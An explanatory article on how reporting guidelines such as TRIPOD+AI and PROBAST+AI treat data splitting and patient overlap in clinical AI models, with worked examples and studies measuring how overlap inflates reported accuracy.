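# What reporting standards for clinical AI require on data splitting and patient overlap

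## How clinical AI models are tested and who sets the rules for reporting it

Clinical AI models are computer programs that estimate something about a patient's health from data such as X-rays, blood results or medical records. A diagnostic model estimates the probability that the patient has a condition now, and a prognostic model estimates the probability of a later event, such as a stroke or a death in hospital. For example, QR4 predicts the chance of a cardiovascular event within ten years, which doctors can use to decide whether to advise a change of lifestyle or prescribe a drug. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a tool for judging the quality of such models, gives that example. Researchers publish thousands of these models every year. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline for reporting this kind of research, cites at least 731 studies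 of covid-19 models from the first twelve months of the pandemic.

### Training, tuning and test sets

Developers start with past cases that have known answers, such as chest X-rays with a diagnosis. They usually divide the cases into three partitions, called the training, tuning and test sets. A program uses the training set to adjust the model's internal numbers so that its predictions move closer to the known answers. Developers then try several versions of the model on the tuning set and keep the version and settings that do best. Finally, they measure the finished model's performance on the test set. A common measure is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which expresses how well the model ranks patients with the condition above patients without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

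The measurement is fair only if no information about the test set has reached the model beforehand. *Convolutional neural networks*, a primer for radiologists, recommends using the test set only once, at the very end of a project. Developers who look at the test result, change the model and look again have in effect turned the test set into a second tuning set. This is one form of data leakage, which occurs when information that should be unavailable to the model reaches it and inflates its measured performance.

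Some developers, often those with little data, use cross-validation instead of one fixed split. They divide the data into, say, five parts, train the model on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. The same leakage can occur in each round.

Internal testing uses held-back data from the same source as the training data, while external testing uses data from elsewhere, typically another hospital. *A transformer-based multi-modal fusion framework for laryngeal lesion classification using contact endoscopy* reports both. The researchers ran five-fold cross-validation on 6,047 throat images of 230 patients from two centres, then tested the chosen model once on 1,800 images of 70 patients from a third.

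External testing is more demanding than internal testing. Hospitals differ in their patients, equipment and practices, and models tend to be less accurate on outside data, often by a lot, according to Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020), in *Inconsistency in the use of the term “validation”*. They regard a subset split from the same dataset as most likely insufficient, even if developers never used it for training or tuning. External testing also largely avoids patient overlap, meaning data from the same patient in more than one partition, because few patients will have records at both the development and test hospitals. But it is uncommon in some fields. Hashim, Gismalla and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, reviewed 16 publications on models that measure bone loss around the teeth and found an external test set in only two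 studies. In the others, the reliability of the test depends on how the researchers split their own data.

### Two meanings of "validation"

Many papers call the tuning set the "validation set", which is the standard term in machine learning. In medicine, validating a model usually means testing the finished product, so "validation set" can mean either the data developers used to choose a model or the data they used to test it. Kim and colleagues checked 201 papers on deep learning for medical images, from 125 journals. "Validation" meant tuning in 118 of them (58.7%), testing in 74 (36.8%), and both in nine (4.5%). Usage was similar in medical and non-medical journals. An accuracy reported "on the validation set" may therefore come from the data developers used to pick the best version of the model, and a reader who takes the term in its medical sense would then overestimate how well the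 model performs.

Kim and colleagues thought that trying to impose one usage would likely be futile, and asked authors to define "validation" early in each paper. They also hoped that the machine learning edition of the TRIPOD guideline, then in preparation, would address the problem. In that edition's glossary, Collins and colleagues note both meanings and use "evaluation data" for the data that measure a finished model. Moons and colleagues, a group with many of the same members, also note both meanings, but keep "validation data" and define it as data for evaluating performance. The two companion documents, published a year apart, therefore differ in their terminology. The terms "tuning set" and "test set" avoid the ambiguity.

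### How one patient ends up in two partitions

Splitting a dataset at random can be a problem when patients supply more than one record, as they often do. Hashim and colleagues note that a full set of dental X-rays contains 14 to 20 images. The throat study above averaged 26.2 images per patient. An MRI scan is a stack of slices, each follow-up visit adds a record, and a pathologist may prepare several slides from one person's tissue.

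If a program then splits the images at random without regard to which patient they came from, most patients with several images end up in both the training set and the test set. Suppose each image independently has an 80% chance of going to the training set and a 20% chance of going to the test set. A patient with *n* images appears in both with probability 1 − 0.8ⁿ − 0.2ⁿ, which is 32% for two images, 59% for four, 96% for fourteen and 99% for twenty. The chance that a given test image has at least one other image from the same patient in the training set is 1 − 0.2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 80% at two images per patient and above 99% at four.

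Images from the same patient can inflate a model's measured accuracy when they are split between the training and test sets, even if the images are not identical. Neighbouring slices of an MRI series look very much alike, so *Deep Convolutional Neural Network for Nasopharyngeal Carcinoma Discrimination on MRI* assigned all of a patient's slices to the same set. A model trained on slice 14 and its diagnosis can easily classify slice 15, and may do so by recognising the patient's anatomy rather than the disease. The amount of inflation varies with the dataset.

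The remedy is a patient-level split, which puts all of a patient's records or images in the same partition. It rarely requires more than a column of patient identifiers, but researchers do not always use the identifiers they have. *MalariaNet*, a paper on a malaria detector for small devices, describes a public collection of 27,558 images of blood cells cut from about 200 patients' slides, or roughly 138 cells per slide. Every image's file name includes the slide's identifier, but researchers have routinely split the collection by cell, as the MalariaNet team did in the first version of their study.

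### Four kinds of rule

Four kinds of rules determine whether readers learn how researchers split their data. Different people set these rules, and the penalties for breaking them vary widely.

| Kind of rule | Who writes it | Whom it binds | What happens to those who ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting guideline | Groups of researchers, statisticians, clinicians and journal editors | Nobody directly | Nothing, unless a journal or funder insists |
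| Risk-of-bias tool | Specialists in research methods | Reviewers who choose to use it | A study with poor or undescribed methods gets a rating of high or unclear risk |
| Journal policy | Editors and publishers | Authors who submit to that journal | The editor can return or reject the paper |
| Regulation | Legislatures and government agencies | Mainly companies that sell a model as a medical device | The company may be unable to sell it lawfully |

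A reporting guideline lists the information a paper must include. Moher, Schulz and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance for Developers of Health Research Reporting Guidelines*, report that the groups writing these guidelines have a median of 22 people, and estimate that the main meeting alone costs about 75,000 Canadian dollars. Many groups first run a Delphi exercise, in which a panel of experts answers a series of questionnaires, each revised in response to the previous answers. In the first round for TRIPOD+AI, 170 people rated 65 candidate items, and an item went forward unchanged if at least 70% called it desirable or essential. The EQUATOR Network, an international body launched in 2008, keeps a free online library of these guidelines and promotes their use (*What we do and how we are organised*). Its chair, Gary Collins, led TRIPOD+AI and helped to write PROBAST+AI.

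Reporting guidelines govern how a study is written up, not how it is conducted. Collins and colleagues state that their guideline does not prescribe how to develop or evaluate a model. Authors who split their data image by image and say so have therefore reported properly, even though their accuracy figure is unreliable. A guideline usually consists of a checklist, whose numbered items authors tick off with a page number, and a longer text that gives the reasons and details behind each item. Authors can fill in the checklist without opening the longer text, so a request that appears only there is easier to miss.

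A risk-of-bias tool is a set of questions that a reviewer uses to judge whether to trust a study's results. The users are mostly researchers writing systematic reviews, but editors and health agencies can use one too. PROBAST+AI has 16 questions on how researchers developed a model and 18 on how they evaluated it. According to *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data*, a review that applied the tool, the reviewer answers each question on a scale from yes to no, or with "no information", and uses the answers to rate each of four domains low, high or unclear. If any domain is rated high, the overall judgement is high.

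The tool and the guideline are linked because a reviewer has only the published account to go on, as Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2021) observe in their *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-AI)*. A study that split its data properly can therefore still be rated "unclear" if the paper doesn't describe the split. The rating does not stop anyone from publishing or using a model, but it weakens the case for it. Hashim and colleagues judged the risk of bias in the dental studies they reviewed mostly high or unclear and the certainty of the evidence very low, and they advised dentists to treat the models as a supervised aid.

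Journal policy can give a reporting guideline some force. In its *Reporting guidelines*, BMJ asks authors to write every research article in accordance with the relevant guideline and to upload a completed checklist giving the page on which each item appears. Other journals only recommend a guideline, and both policies count as endorsement. The effect of endorsement depends on whether an editor or peer reviewer checks the paper against the checklist. Collins and colleagues evidently have this in mind, since they urge editors to enforce the guideline during submission and peer review as well as mention it in their instructions.

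Regulation carries the heaviest penalties but covers the fewest models. A company that wants to sell a diagnostic model as a medical device must satisfy the authorities in each market, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States. Regulators also publish guidance that is not law. The FDA, its Canadian and British counterparts and an international forum of device regulators have issued principles of good machine learning practice, which *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* recommends to developers. The paper treats the European Union's AI Act separately, as a legal obligation. Most published models never become products, so no regulator examines them, and Moons and colleagues describe the use of prediction models in healthcare as largely unregulated. For those models, the published paper may be the only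 account of the data split available to people outside the team.

### A specimen sentence

A paper might describe its split like this:

> Images were randomly divided into training (80%) and test (20%) sets.

The sentence fits at least three different studies, although it gives the partitions, their proportions and the method, and a hurried peer reviewer could well accept it. The researchers may have shuffled the images one by one, in which case patients with several images almost certainly appear in more than one partition. They may have shuffled the patients and then reported the result in images, as people who work with images tend to do. Or each patient may have supplied a single image, so that no overlap was possible. The word "images" suggests the first reading, but the reader cannot confirm it because the sentence gives no number of patients. The sentence also doesn't mention a tuning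 set, so the reader cannot tell whether the researchers chose their settings on the test data.

A reporting standard can require up to three things: that authors describe the split, that they state whether they split by image, visit or patient, and that they confirm that no patient is in more than one partition. The example describes the split but gives only a hint of the level and doesn't address patient overlap. Adding the sentence "All images from one patient went to the same set" would meet all three requirements.

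Some researchers have stated for years that their partitions share no patients. *CheXNet* (2017), a paper on a model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays, gives the number of patients and images in each partition and includes the sentence "There is no patient overlap between the sets." The training set has 28,744 patients, the tuning set 1,672 and the test set 389. These add up to the 30,805 patients in the whole dataset, as expected if no patient is in more than one set, but the image counts fall 6,712 short of the dataset's 112,120. Reporting has been worse in digital pathology. *Reproducibility of deep learning in digital pathology whole slide image analysis* describes rebuilding published models that read scanned tissue slides. None of the original papers contained enough information to tell whether similar slides had crossed between partitions.

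## How patient overlap inflates measured accuracy

### Recognising the patient instead of the disease

Patient overlap raises measured accuracy because models can often recognise a person more easily than a disease. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, illustrate this with four imaginary people. The two healthy ones walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and the two with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed is a poor guide to who is ill, so a model tested on a person absent from its training set is right about half the time. But if researchers measure each person ten times and split the forty measurements at random, a test measurement of 0.4 will have several matches in the training set, all from a healthy person. The model can then score 100% by matching speeds, without learning anything about Parkinson's disease.

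Medical imaging datasets usually give every image of a patient the same label, based on that patient's diagnosis. The images also share features unrelated to the disease, such as the shape of the skull or the noise of a particular scanner. A feature found in only one patient always appears with that patient's label, so training pushes the model to associate the two. This association doesn't help the model diagnose new patients, but it leads to the right answer on another image of the same patient, which the test counts as a correct diagnosis.

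Most kinds of clinical data contain features that can identify the patient. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) compares the anatomy visible in a 3D scan to a biometric signature, and the review *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* adds scanner noise, head position and movement. *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies* (2026) describes a dataset that pairs 29,083 chest X-rays with values from health records. Each patient has one set of values, and only 152 of the 9,821 distinct sets occur in more than one patient. All of a patient's X-rays also have the same labels, so a model can identify a patient it saw in training from the record values, without using the image, and repeat the labels. Clinical notes may identify patients through a rare mix of conditions or a doctor's habits of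 phrasing. Matching notes to patients is also a research task, which *Comparing representations of long clinical texts for the task of patient note-identification* (2025) defines as deciding whether a given note belongs with a patient's other notes.

*Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification* (Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues, 2021) clearly shows that a model can score highly just by recognizing patients. The researchers took brain scans of 200 people, half of them with Alzheimer's disease, and replaced each person's diagnosis with a random label. This left nothing medical to learn, so accuracy should have been about 50%. Three image models scored 49% to 53% when the researchers split the data by person, and 94% to 96% when they split it by slice.

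### How many test images have a sibling in training

How much overlap changes a reported figure depends partly on how many test images have a sibling, meaning another image of the same patient, in the training set. The earlier figures for an 80/20 split extend to any split. Let *f* be the share of images that go to training and *m* the number of images per patient. Each of a test image's *m* − 1 siblings independently misses the training set with probability 1 − *f*, so the share of test images with at least one sibling in training is

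1 − (1 − *f*)^(*m* − 1)

| Training share *f* | 2 images per patient | 3 images | 5 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 94% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 96% | 99.8% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 99% | 99.99% |

A larger training share exposes more of the test set, so ten-fold cross-validation, which trains on 90% of the data each time, exposes more than a single 70/30 split. Real patients also differ in how many images they have, so the formula has to be averaged over images. If half the patients have one image and half have three, the mean is two, but three quarters of the images come from the patients with three. The exposed share at *f* = 0.8 is then 0.75 × 96%, or 72%, rather than the 80% obtained by using the mean.

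In public brain-tumour datasets, nearly every test image can come from a patient who also appears in the training set. One widely used collection, hosted on Figshare, has 3,064 MRI slices from only 233 patients, or about 13 each, and other datasets include its images. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) traced 201 test images in one of these derived datasets back to Figshare and found that 95.5% had a slice from the same patient in training. *Does the Quantum Layer Help?* (Duong, Maswita and colleagues, 2026) traced 917 test images in the same dataset by also searching for mirrored and rotated copies, and all but two shared a patient with the training set.

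The inflation also depends on how much better the model does on patients it has seen. Take a hypothetical model that is right on 95% of images from seen patients and 75% of images from new ones. With two images per patient and an 80/20 split by image, about 80% of test images come from seen patients, so the measured accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.91. The paper would report 9 errors per hundred images, but a clinic would see 25 per hundred on new patients. With three images per patient the reported accuracy is 0.94, and it can never go above 0.95. Readers cannot work back from 0.91 to 0.75, even if they know that the split was by image, because the paper gives no separate score for new patients. Often they don't know how the data were split. Only four of the 16 dental publications that Hashim and colleagues reviewed confirmed a patient-level split.

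The exposed share is close to 100% with even a few images per patient, so the inflation is roughly the difference between accuracy on seen and new patients. No formula gives that difference, so researchers have to measure it by training the same model under both kinds of split.

### Measurements from 2026

The largest recent effect comes from voice recordings. In *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026) cut interviews with 189 people, 56 of whom had depression according to a questionnaire, into 6,545 segments. They set aside 38 speakers and used half of each one's segments, 714 in total, as the test set. The first training set had 5,117 segments from the other 151 people. To create overlap, they replaced 714 of these with the test speakers' unused segments, leaving the test set and the amount of training data unchanged.

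A fine-tuned speech model detected depression with 97.65% accuracy when its training and test data shared speakers and 58.74% when they did not. About 70% of the 189 people were not depressed, so a program that called everyone healthy might well have beaten the second figure. The researchers also measured how often each model could identify which of the 38 speakers was talking (chance is 2.6%). The model that reached 97.65% identified the right speaker 91% of the time. Another family of models did so at most 10% of the time, and their accuracy rose by no more than about 8 points with overlap. With an added component designed to remove the speaker's identity, the model still identified 67% of speakers, and its accuracy was still far higher with overlap (94.78%) than without it (62.36%). However, all of these figures rest on only one random choice of 38 test speakers.

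The effect was much smaller for brain tumours. Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, trained four image models on the Figshare collection to distinguish three types of tumour. They ran five-fold cross-validation twice, splitting once by patient and once by image, and kept the number of images and the mix of tumours in each fold the same. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the three tumour types, was 0.925 to 0.946 by patient and 0.967 to 0.982 by image. The difference was 3 to 5 points for every model. For ResNet50, splitting by image cut the apparent error rate from 6.1% to 1.8%. Overlap also made the models' confidence look more reliable. The average gap between ResNet50's confidence and its actual accuracy was 3.2 points by patient and 0.3 by image, so someone who saw only the by-image result might wrongly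 conclude that doctors could rely on the model's probabilities.

Li and Oluwadare then tried to isolate the effect of siblings, meaning other images from the same patient. They kept the test images fixed and added to the training set either siblings of those images or images of the same tumour type from other patients. Siblings raised ResNet50's score by 5.9 points in one fold and 0.2 in another, and DenseNet121's by 4.5 and 1.9. Only the 5.9-point gain remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Siblings also share a scanner and a tumour position, and the experiment could not separate the effects of these from the effect of the patient's identity. This matters little for judging a reported score, because a model has no labelled images of a new patient from which to link any of these cues to a diagnosis.

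Duong and colleagues give better evidence on where the inflation occurs. They used a merged collection of 7,200 brain images from the data-sharing site Kaggle. In an earlier version of the study, they kept detected duplicates in the same fold but did not group images by patient. When they repeated the work with patients grouped as well, their fine-tuned models lost 3.3 to 3.6 points. Scores fell by 3.5 to 4.6 points on images that had shared only a patient with the training data. On images with no known link to the training data, scores changed by less than 2 points in either direction, which is within the margin of error. The researchers had earlier put the effect of leakage at under half a point, and now say this was wrong.

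Patient overlap can also inflate accuracy substantially on brain-wave recordings (EEG), as it can on voice recordings. In a simulated example from *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), with 30 people and 20 short recordings each, accuracy is 97.0% when the recordings are shuffled and 71.0% when each person is held out in turn. The survey *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (2026) describes similar drops in real studies, from above 95% to about 60%.

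### Earlier experiments and an objection

Saeb and colleagues argued in 2017 that patient overlap generally inflates measured accuracy. They used smartphone motion data from 30 people, divided into 10,299 records, to recognise activities such as walking and sitting. When they split the records at random, the error was about 2% even with only two people in the dataset. When they split them by person, the error was 27% with two people and fell to between 7% and 9% with all 30. They then simulated a disease and tested each trained model on ten new simulated people to find its true error. The split by person gave an error close to the true one, while the random split gave one that was far too low.

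One of the paper's reviewers, Max Little, disagreed with the remedy and replied in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017). He accepted that models can confuse identity with diagnosis, but argued that changing the split doesn't fix this. If each person's data form their own cluster, leaving a person out removes part of the pattern the model needs to learn, so the score may be lower partly because the model had too little to learn from. He also warned that results from a split by person can be falsely reassuring. If all the healthy people in a dataset are younger than the sick ones, a model can detect age instead of disease, and the split won't reveal it.

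The warning about age is right and applies to every study described here. The argument about missing data looks weaker after the newer experiments. If splitting by patient made models worse in general, Duong and colleagues should have seen worse performance on images with no link to the training data, and they did not. In any case, a clinic that uses a model on new patients will also lack their earlier data, so a score obtained without those data is the relevant one.

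Another reviewer, Gaël Varoquaux, argued that the intended use should decide the split. A model that diagnoses new patients should be tested on new patients. A model that follows one patient over time may learn from that patient's earlier measurements, and should be tested on later ones. Saeb and colleagues agreed, and added that a random split is wrong for this second use too, because it lets the model use a patient's later measurements to predict earlier ones.

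Later experiments measured the effect in brain scans and in optical coherence tomography (OCT), which uses light to image thin layers of tissue such as the retina. The first five rows of the table are from Yagis and colleagues, who used the ResNet-18 model to distinguish patients from healthy people. The last three are from *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage* (Tampu, Eklund and Haj-Hosseini, 2022).

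| Task | People | Accuracy, split by image | Accuracy, split by person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease, MRI (OASIS) | 200 | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| Alzheimer's disease, MRI (ADNI) | 200 | 96.9% | 68.7% |
| Alzheimer's disease, MRI (small samples of OASIS) | 34 | 99.0% | 57.5% |
| Parkinson's disease, MRI (PPMI) | 200 | 96.1% | 48.1% |
| Parkinson's disease, MRI (Versilia) | 34 | 92.6% | 51.4% |
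| Retinal disease, OCT (Srinivasan) | 45 | 89.9% | 60.3% |
| Retinal disease, OCT (Kermany, version 3) | 5,319 | 73.8% | 67.1% |
| Breast cancer, OCT (AIIMS) | 45 | 97.8% | 93.5% |

The Parkinson's results are the most striking. The model did no better than chance when the data were split by person, but it looked ready for use when they were split by slice. Cutting the Alzheimer's data from 200 people to 34 lowered accuracy under the split by person but not under the split by slice, so small studies can look as good as large ones. Yagis and colleagues note that their models fitted the training data too closely. More careful training might have raised the scores in the last column and narrowed the gap.

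Tampu and colleagues also tested a popular retinal dataset as its creators had distributed it. In version 2, the training and test sets overlapped by 92%. A model scored 91.1% on that split, but only 66.9% when the researchers divided the same data by person. Other researchers who used the provided split would have reported inflated accuracy.

### When the effect is small

The inflation depends on how much a model gains from recognising the patient. Overlap matters less when the task is easy even on new people. In the breast cancer data, a model could already reach 93.5% on new people, which left little to gain.

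Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, show the same pattern with scans that map how strongly activity in different brain regions moves together. They predicted age, reasoning scores and attention problems, and measured success by the correlation between predicted and actual values. Without leakage, the correlations were 0.80 for age, 0.30 for reasoning and 0.01 for attention problems. Duplicating 20% of the participants, so that copies could fall on both sides of the split, raised these by 0.04, 0.14 and 0.28. A model that could not predict attention problems seemed to do so moderately well. Having relatives on both sides raised the correlations by only 0.02 at most, and by 0.02 to 0.04 in a dataset made up entirely of twins.

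Adding patients also reduces the bias, because one person is harder to pick out among many. In the simulation by Saeb and colleagues, the bias shrank as they added people but had not disappeared at 32, the largest number they simulated.

Recognising a patient reveals less when that patient's images have different labels, which probably explains why patient overlap had only a small effect in a study of eye photographs. Ullah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition*, studied a dataset with one photograph of each eye per patient. Just over half of the recorded diseases affected only one eye. They compared a model trained on a random split with one trained on a patient-level split, using the same test eyes for both. Where the patient's other eye had been in training, the random split raised the AUC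 by 0.012, averaged over three repeats. Where neither eye had been in training, it lowered the AUC by 0.004. The rise was similar in all three repeats, but it was not statistically significant in the one repeat tested. Copying each patient's diagnosis onto both eyes, a common shortcut with this dataset, had a larger effect and lowered the AUC by 0.027.

Small effects can still mislead when researchers compare models. In the brain tumour study by Li and Oluwadare, the best two models were less than one point apart whether the data were split by image or by patient. Patient overlap added 3 to 4 points to each model's score, and the model that ranked first under the image split ranked second under the patient split. However, this reversal did not recur when they repeated the experiment with new random splits.

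### Other routes for leakage

Patient overlap is one of several ways information about the test set can reach a model. Splitting the data by patient does not prevent some of the others.

- Researchers may process all the data before they split it. Rosenblatt and colleagues picked the most predictive brain connections using the training and test data together, and the correlation for attention problems went from 0.01 to 0.48, a bigger jump than duplicated participants caused. Not every such step inflates results. Correcting for differences between scanning sites on the whole dataset changed almost nothing, and removing the influence of other variables in the same way lowered the scores. The safe practice is to calculate everything from the training set alone, as the team behind *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026) did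 when filling in missing values and choosing which words in clinical notes to count.
- Developers often add flipped or rotated versions of images to enlarge a dataset. If they do this before splitting, versions of one image can land on both sides. A patient-level split prevents this, provided that each new version keeps its patient identifier.
- Merged public datasets can contain the same image several times. The Kaggle collection that Duong and colleagues audited was a new release whose curator said that duplicates were gone. They found that 1,269 of its 1,600 test images (79%) had a copy in the training set. Many copies were mirrored or rotated, and the team's first search had missed them.
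- A predictor can give away the outcome. *Unmasking biases and navigating pitfalls in the ophthalmic artificial intelligence lifecycle* cites models that used an antibiotic prescription to predict sepsis and a hospital chaplain's blessing to predict death. In images, a ruler or a pen mark beside a suspicious lesion can do the same.
- Information can come from the future. In the chest X-ray dataset described earlier, each patient's labels came from one admission but applied to X-rays from all of them, so some images had a diagnosis that doctors made only later. Splitting by date has the opposite weakness, since a patient with visits before and after the cut-off will be on both sides.
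- Language models add a newer route, because users can put worked examples in the prompt. The researchers in *Prompting is not enough* (2026) used a model to rate conversations in children's clinics, and chose examples that excluded the recording under test. They later found that for three of 21 recordings the examples included another recording of the same patient.

### Why external testing does not always help

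Testing on another hospital's patients normally removes patient overlap, but datasets with different names can contain the same patients. Duong and colleagues found that SARTAJ, another public brain tumour collection, contains many slices from the Figshare one. A team that trained on one and tested on the other could report an external test that partly reused its own training patients. Tampu and colleagues list two studies that trained on version 2 of the Kermany retinal dataset and tested on version 3, which is a release of the same collection. The studies reported scores of 99.6% and 99.8%. An external test also doesn't help if a company first trained the model on undisclosed data that already included the outside images.

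Some leakage also inflates accuracy at other hospitals. If doctors everywhere prescribe antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, a model that relies on the prescription will score well at any hospital but be useless for early warning.

A low external score does not show how much overlap inflated the internal score. Duong and colleagues trained models on tumours from Figshare and tested them on tumours that came only from SARTAJ. Accuracy was 36% to 39%, compared with 33% for guessing. Their comparison of the two splits found that leakage raised accuracy by 3 to 8 points, so most of the drop must come from differences between the sources. *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs* reports a smaller drop in a blind competition to detect autism from brain scans, where the best entries had an AUC of about 0.80 on hidden data and 0.72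 at a hospital added later. Overlap is unlikely to explain this drop because the competition kept its test data hidden.

Separating the two causes requires an external test and a patient-level split within one source, and the split requires knowing which images belong to which patient. The merged Kaggle collection has no patient identifiers. Duong and colleagues recovered the identifiers for 4,846 of the 5,400 tumour images by matching each image to its original. For the other 554, and for all 1,800 images without a tumour, they could not tell which came from the same person.

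## TRIPOD+AI, the guideline for prediction models

Readers can judge whether patient overlap has inflated a result only if the paper describes how the data were split. The main guideline on what to report for clinical prediction models is TRIPOD+AI, which Gary Collins, Karel Moons and colleagues published in the BMJ in April 2024. TRIPOD stands for Transparent Reporting of a multivariable prediction model for Individual Prognosis Or Diagnosis. The guideline's request to rule out patient overlap is in a supplementary file, not on the form that authors fill in.

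### The 2015 version

*Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis* (Collins, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) set out the first version, a checklist of 22 items designed mainly for regression models. A regression model multiplies each predictor, such as age or blood pressure, by a fixed weight and turns the total into a probability. One item therefore required authors to publish all the weights, so that anyone could calculate a prediction.

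No item required authors to report whether they had divided their data. They did have to describe the sources of their development and validation data separately, list any differences between the two, name their method of internal validation and give the number of participants in each analysis. A team that did all this would probably have mentioned any split.

The gap is understandable. The 2015 group worried mostly about overfitting, which they attributed to too few outcome events for the number of candidate predictors and to the ways researchers select predictors. They recommended cross-validation or bootstrapping, which draws repeated random samples from the data. Both methods reuse the whole study sample, so there may be no fixed test set to describe. Regression studies also often have one row of data per patient, in which case no patient can be in two partitions. The group did strongly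 recommend testing a finished model on other participants' data, but they put that advice in the introduction, not the checklist.

### One line on the form

TRIPOD+AI replaced the 2015 checklist, which Collins and colleagues say should no longer be used. It covers both regression and machine learning, but is intended mainly for models that do not generate text or images (a separate guideline, TRIPOD-LLM, covers language models). It has 27 items, divided into 52 subitems. Item 12a, which had no counterpart in 2015, requires authors to describe how they used the data, "including whether the data were partitioned, considering any sample size requirements".

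Read literally, the item on partitioning needs only a yes or no. It doesn't cover patient overlap or the level at which the data are split, and the word "leakage" isn't on the form.

A panel rated candidate items for TRIPOD+AI in two rounds, and in July 2022 participants in a 28-person meeting voted on 17 items, nearly all of them new or reworded. Collins and colleagues do not describe any rating or vote on the more detailed requests in the supplementary file. Their list of noteworthy changes since 2015 includes fairness, open science and patient involvement, but not data splitting.

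### The expanded checklist and the glossary

*TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a 14-page document that repeats every item and adds detailed requests as bullet points. Under item 12a, authors should report "whether and how" they partitioned the data, why, and whether each partition was large enough. If they split the data into training and test sets, they should confirm that there was no data leakage. If the data contain several records or samples from the same person, they should also confirm "no leakage of individuals across any of the partitioned data", or describe how they handled it.

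That last bullet is the closest TRIPOD+AI comes to asking for a patient-level split. It does not mention the patient level, but authors can hardly confirm that there is no overlap without having split by patient or checked afterwards. The word "any" also covers overlap between the training and tuning sets, which doesn't expose the test set but can lead developers to pick the wrong version of a model. Authors can instead describe how they handled the overlap, which allows for studies that follow the same patients over time and test on their later records, the design that Varoquaux defended.

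The request applies only when patients have several records, so if a paper contains no confirmation, the reader can't tell whether each patient had only one image or the authors overlooked the bullet. Authors can also give the more general confirmation in good faith and be wrong, as Duong and colleagues could have done before they grouped their images by patient.

Some datasets, such as the Kaggle brain tumour collection, have no patient identifiers, so authors who use them cannot check whether the same patient appears in both the training and test sets. Collins and colleagues ask authors to say so clearly when they lack the information for an item, so a paper that uses such a dataset should state that patients may overlap.

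Leakage comes up under four other items in the expanded checklist:

- Under 12c, which covers model building, authors who used cross-validation should confirm whether all of a person's records were in the same fold. They should also clarify whether they repeated every step of model building in each round. This would expose the error that Rosenblatt and colleagues simulated when they picked the most predictive brain connections from the whole dataset.
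- Under 11, authors who filled in missing values should confirm that they did so separately for the training and test data.
- Items 8c and 9b concern human judgement. A person who assesses the outcome should not know the predictor values, and a person who interprets a scan as a predictor may need to do so without seeing the other predictors or the outcome.

The guideline's only other statement about patient overlap is in the glossary, a box in the main article. TRIPOD+AI defines evaluation data (its term for a test set) as distinct from the data used for training, tuning or choosing a model, with "no overlap in participants" between training and evaluation data. By this definition, images held back in an image-level split are not proper evaluation data if the same patients also have images in the training set. The definition applies to every study, including those with one record per patient.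 But it doesn't require authors to report anything, and they don't have to give a page number for it in the checklist.

### What the other items add

Several other items help a reader reconstruct the split. The table shows what the form requires for each item and what the expanded checklist adds that is relevant to the split. In the second column, "development" means building a model and "evaluation" means testing one.

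| Item | Type of study | On the form | Added in the expanded checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5a | Both | Sources of the development and evaluation data, separately | How the authors created any synthetic data |
| 10 | Both | How the authors arrived at the study size, separately for development and evaluation | A justification if they made no formal calculation |
| 12a | Development | How they used the data, including whether they partitioned them | How and why they partitioned them; confirmation of no leakage and no individuals in more than one partition |
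| 12c | Development | Type of model, all building steps, tuning, method of internal validation | Whether each person's records were in one fold |
| 16 | Both | Differences between development and evaluation data in setting, eligibility, outcome and predictors | Nothing on the split |
| 21 | Both | Number of participants and outcome events in each analysis, such as training, tuning and testing | Number of individuals, if they have several records each |

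Readers can learn from item 5a whether the test was internal or external. If authors name their public datasets, readers can also look up where the images came from, and a careful reader might discover that SARTAJ contains slices from the Figshare collection. Item 10 is less useful here because it does not specify a unit for study size. The throat study described earlier could give its size as 6,047 images or 230 patients, and the first figure makes it look much larger.

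Item 16 concerns differences between the development and evaluation data, and a random split produces almost none. Researchers who randomly split one hospital's images could truthfully report that both sets had the same setting, eligibility criteria, outcome and predictors. The two sets would be most similar if they shared patients.

Item 21 is the most useful of these because it lets readers check for overlap by arithmetic. Suppose a study uses every one of its *N* patients, with *a* patients in the training set and *b* in the test set. The number in both sets is then

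*a* + *b* − *N*

If a dataset has 1,000 patients with four images each, a patient-level 80/20 split puts 800 patients in the training set and 200 in the test set, which add up to 1,000. If the researchers split by image instead, about 998 patients would have an image in the training set and about 590 in the test set. The sum exceeds 1,000 by about 590, which is the number of patients in both sets. If there is also a tuning set, a patient in all three sets counts twice in the excess, but any excess still proves overlap. The patient counts in *CheXNet* show no excess.

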